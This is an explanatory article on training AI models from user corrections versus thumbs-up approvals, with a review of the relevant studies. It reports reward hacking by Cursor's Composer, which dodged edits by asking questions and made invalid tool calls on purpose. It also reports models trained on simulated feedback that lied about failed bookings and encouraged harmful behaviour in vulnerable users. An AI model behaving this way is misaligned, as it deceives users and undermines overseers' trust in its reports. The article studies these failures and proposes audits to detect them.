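Quick, accurate corrections don't guarantee a good model. Sporring describes a test in which five people outlined organoids, small lab-grown tissues, with two programs, CellPose and a version of Segment Anything adapted to microscopy. Both took 0.7 seconds per object. The outlines people made with CellPose scored higher, at 0.76 against 0.72, but on new test images CellPose scored lower, at 0.42 against 0.51.

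It is even harder to tell whether correcting a model is worth the effort, because that effort includes the early period when the model is of little help. In another study in Sporring's review, a physician outlined 933 hearts in CT scans while a model learned from the corrections. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each, compared with 421 by hand. That average leaves out the work on all the previous scans, including the slower early ones.

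### RootPainter at equal annotation time

Smith, Han and colleagues (2022), in *RootPainter*, made a direct attempt at the effort question in the equal-time test mentioned earlier. For each of three sets of images, two of the researchers spent up to two hours marking the model's mistakes while it trained (corrective annotation), then the same length of time labelling images without seeing any predictions (dense annotation). The team then compared the trained models' measurements with manual ones on images outside the training set. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the manual measurements that the model's measurements explain:

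| Images | Corrective, annotator A | Corrective, annotator B | Dense, annotator A | Dense, annotator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil pores | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Root nodules | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Roots | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Corrective annotation averaged 0.80 and dense annotation 0.75, which is not a significant difference. If the results are treated as six independent pairs, the 95% interval for the difference is about −0.1 to +0.2, so corrections could be substantially better, no better, or modestly worse. The fixed order also adds doubt, because annotators did the dense labelling second, when they already knew the images but may have been tired.

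Dense labelling was ahead after 30 minutes, but corrections had overtaken it by the end, which makes sense if a model has to be fairly good before its mistakes are worth correcting. Smith and colleagues began each corrective run with six clear examples because training had gone wrong in early trials that used corrections from the start.

Their nodule results also show that a simple fix can matter more than the type of feedback. Annotator B's corrective model counted tiny specks as nodules. Ignoring anything smaller than 284 pixels raised its $R^2$ from 0.69 to 0.90, a larger gain than switching methods produced in any of the six comparisons. The researchers found that threshold on the same images they used for scoring, so the gain on new images would probably be smaller.

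RootPainter can also score a model during training by treating the corrected image as the truth. *New interactive machine learning tool for marine image analysis* notes that this avoids the need for separate manual annotations. But the less carefully people correct the image, the better the model appears to be. Suppose an image has 100 root pixels, the model finds 80 of them, and the annotator adds only 5 of the 20 it missed. The program will score the model at 80 out of 85, or 94%. If the annotator had added none, the score would be 100%. The $R^2$ figures avoid this problem because they come from independent measurements.

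### Comparing corrections with approvals at equal time

RootPainter compares corrections with dense labelling rather than approval labels, so it doesn't show whether an hour of corrections is more useful than an hour of thumbs up and down. A developer with 240 hours of paid time could test this for the email assistant as follows, using invented numbers.

1. Recruit 60 people for four hours each and randomly assign half to correct drafts and half to approve or reject them. Give everyone a short brief with each request, so that they know what the sender wants.
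2. Divide each half into five teams of six. If a correction takes 60 seconds, including reading, and an approval takes 15, each team's 24 hours produce 1,440 corrections or 5,760 labels.
3. Train one model per team from the same starting model, with the same computing budget and the same number of attempts to tune the settings. Use the combined loss for corrections and, for labels, a method that accepts separate good and bad examples.
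4. Have each of the ten models answer the same 300 new requests. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote a draft judge whether it could go out unchanged, and they count serious errors separately.
5. Give the models to new users and measure how long they take to finish an email.

Suppose reviewers would send 66%, 63%, 68%, 61% and 67% of the drafts from the five models trained on corrections, and 60%, 62%, 57%, 61% and 60% from the five trained on approval labels. The averages are 65% and 60%, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 1 to 9 percentage points. Corrections would then probably be better, though by an uncertain amount. If the developer had instead trained one model on all the corrections and one on all the labels, nobody could tell how much of the difference came from the particular people who took part.

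Without further annotation, the developer can reduce the 1,440 corrections to the labels "changed" and "unchanged" and train a second model on those labels alone. If it does nearly as well as the model trained on the full corrections, either the words of the corrections added little or the training failed to use them.

The developer should also compare the new models with the starting model to judge whether the work was worthwhile. If a correction-trained model saves new users 10 seconds per email, it takes 8,640 emails to save as much time as the 24 hours its team spent.

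When a product is already in use, Tom's corrections take no extra time because he edits the emails he needs anyway, while a thumbs up takes an extra click. An old log can't replace the trial either. As Sporring points out, it records only how people corrected the drafts they saw, not how they would have responded to others.

### Rewards that invite gaming

So far, the number of corrections has served only to evaluate a model. If training rewards the model for needing fewer corrections, it will reinforce anything that reduces them, not just better drafts. The assistant could write "Could we find another time for the budget meeting?", which is hard to fault because it contains no date. It could avoid difficult requests by asking questions. Or it could add "I've checked this against your calendar", which makes Tom less likely to check for himself.

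Cursor reported a case of avoidance from real use in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). The company trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to people's code. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Through monitoring, the team noticed that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward.

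A simplified reward shows why this happens. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns 1, an edit that the user undoes earns −1, and a question earns 0. If the user will keep the edit with probability $p$, editing earns $2p - 1$ on average, so Composer earns more by asking a question whenever $p$ is below 0.5, even if the request is clear. A penalty of 0.4 for each question would lower that threshold to 0.3, but would also discourage questions that Composer ought to ask. Holding back can also be intended behavior rather than gaming, as with the Tab reward that Jain describes, which Cursor's team designed so that the model would stay silent when it was unsure.

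Composer's other trick involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. The team had been discarding training examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by making an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. The team now counts invalid calls as negative examples.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is riskier in live training but also more likely to be caught, because real users want their work done and will object. That is reasonable for tricks that users notice, but Composer typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a subtle bug can take months to be noticed. In a live comparison, training increased the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. However, code can stay in place because nobody has examined it, and the post gives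 no absolute rates or margins of error.

Such behaviour can also arise without live feedback. Cursor reports unexpected reward hacking in a later version, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks where automated tests could supply the reward.

### Steering the user

The most alarming evidence of manipulation comes from simulated approval labels. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but its booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs down, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

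In another setting, users talked about problems such as substance abuse, and some approved of answers that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions. It encouraged the behaviour in those users and gave everyone else sensible advice, so an average over all users would have looked fine. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change.

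The researchers' remedies only partly worked. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking people out of making them. Adding general safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but made the model look better on the standard tests.

These experiments show that training *can* produce such strategies, but not how often it does so with real people. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and they acknowledge that one of the four was unrealistic. They did find similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

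Meta saw a much milder effect with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses people would mark with a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of messages. They then trained chat models on a mixture of that reward and rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on the heart reward increased hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%. Automated scores for helpfulness and safety fell.

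People often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and a model trained too hard on them repeated phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model had looked very reliable before this because, across ten earlier model versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But nobody had trained those versions to raise the score, so the test couldn't show the effect of doing so.

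In a newer example, from a mental-health chatbot called Ash, a drop in signs of distress could have been mistaken for success. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, wanted more users to come back. They simulated 1,500 conversations for each of several possible rewards and estimated how likely each user was to return. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the improvement they got from a mixture of 26 signals. With one reward based on agreement, signs of distress also fell by 1.8 percentage points. But users' messages were 2.9 words shorter on average, and the researchers concluded that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

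One of their trained models scored well on predicted return even though its replies had degenerated into repetitions of a filler token. The fault was obvious from reading the simulated conversations, so anyone who trains on user feedback should read a sample of the output, however good the scores are.

### Do corrections resist gaming better than approvals?

There is a good argument that corrections are less likely than approval labels to reward a pleasing tone over accuracy. When Tom gives a model's draft a thumbs up, the label records only that he liked it, so a cheerful tone can earn approval for a draft with the wrong date. A correction contains a specific alternative. If Tom changes "Thursday" to "Friday", training on his version makes "Friday" more likely, whatever the draft's tone. His text also comes from outside the model, although people keep much of a draft they edit, so the model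 has some influence on it.

This protection depends on training with the words of the correction. If a developer reduces each correction to an edit count and rewards low counts, an unedited draft counts as an approval, and the model again has an incentive to please or evade. Composer exploited a reward of roughly this kind by asking clarifying questions.

A human correction can be wrong, too. *SWE-Touch* (2026) tests coding agents in projects where a user's edit conflicts with the task. It examined failures on tasks that the agents had previously solved, and in 63.3% of them the conflicting edit was still in effect at the end of the run. The figure was above 70% for three of the models but 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which more often replaced the edit with a wrong fix of its own. Agents that revised or removed the edit more often tended to lose less performance. Training an agent to preserve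 whatever the user typed could therefore make this problem worse.

Neither corrections nor approval labels help with an error that nobody notices. Suppose Tom asks the assistant to book a room and the booking fails. If the draft admits this, Tom has to rewrite it, and the edit cost is 0.5. If the draft claims success, the edit cost is 1 if he notices and rewrites it, and 0 if he doesn't. An assistant trained to minimize edit cost therefore does better by lying whenever Tom notices less than half the time. The calculation is much the same with approvals. Imitation and preference pairs don't reward the lie for escaping notice, but imitation would still train the assistant to copy the false sentence because Tom sent it.

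The theory has the same gap. If a draft contains an error that Tom can't see, he has no chance of turning it into the best possible text, so Misra and colleagues' guarantee that editing brings the text closer to the ideal no longer holds.

None of these studies trained one model on corrections and another on approvals and then compared how much each gamed its feedback. The advantage of corrections is plausible for visible mistakes, but it has not been measured.

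### Audits, mixed feedback and assisted review

An independent audit helps most when the auditor can see more than the user could. An auditor who reads only Tom's sent email will believe the room is booked, and would need the booking system's records to find out that it isn't. The sample should be random, with extra cases from small groups of users, because a model that misleads 2% of people will mislead only about four in a random sample of 200. The developer should also keep some audits out of training. In the booking experiment, filtering the training data removed the lies but led to subtler steering, which a separate audit of completed bookings could have revealed.

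Combining several kinds of feedback makes it harder for a model to raise its score with a single trick. For the email assistant, a developer could combine the text of corrections with later reversals, occasional explicit ratings and a penalty for unnecessary questions. Zhu and colleagues found that only their 26-signal mixture raised appreciation and positive feelings without a significant change in distress. A different reward, which discouraged long messages from users, had the highest predicted return, but the researchers rejected it because people disclosed less. Even with a mixture, someone therefore has to decide what is unacceptable regardless of its effect on the score. The extra signals also have to cover the behaviour in question, which may be why general safety data helped so little in the experiments by Williams and colleagues.

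Assisted review makes people more likely to notice errors. The assistant's interface could show "Room booking: failed" beside the draft, using the booking system's record rather than the model's account. It could also highlight every date and name and show the source beside it. If this raised the chance that Tom notices a false booking from 30% to 80%, lying would no longer give the model an advantage in the example above. But Tom might stop reading anything that isn't highlighted. A developer can test for this by planting errors both inside and outside the highlighted text, then comparing how many errors people fix with and without the highlights.
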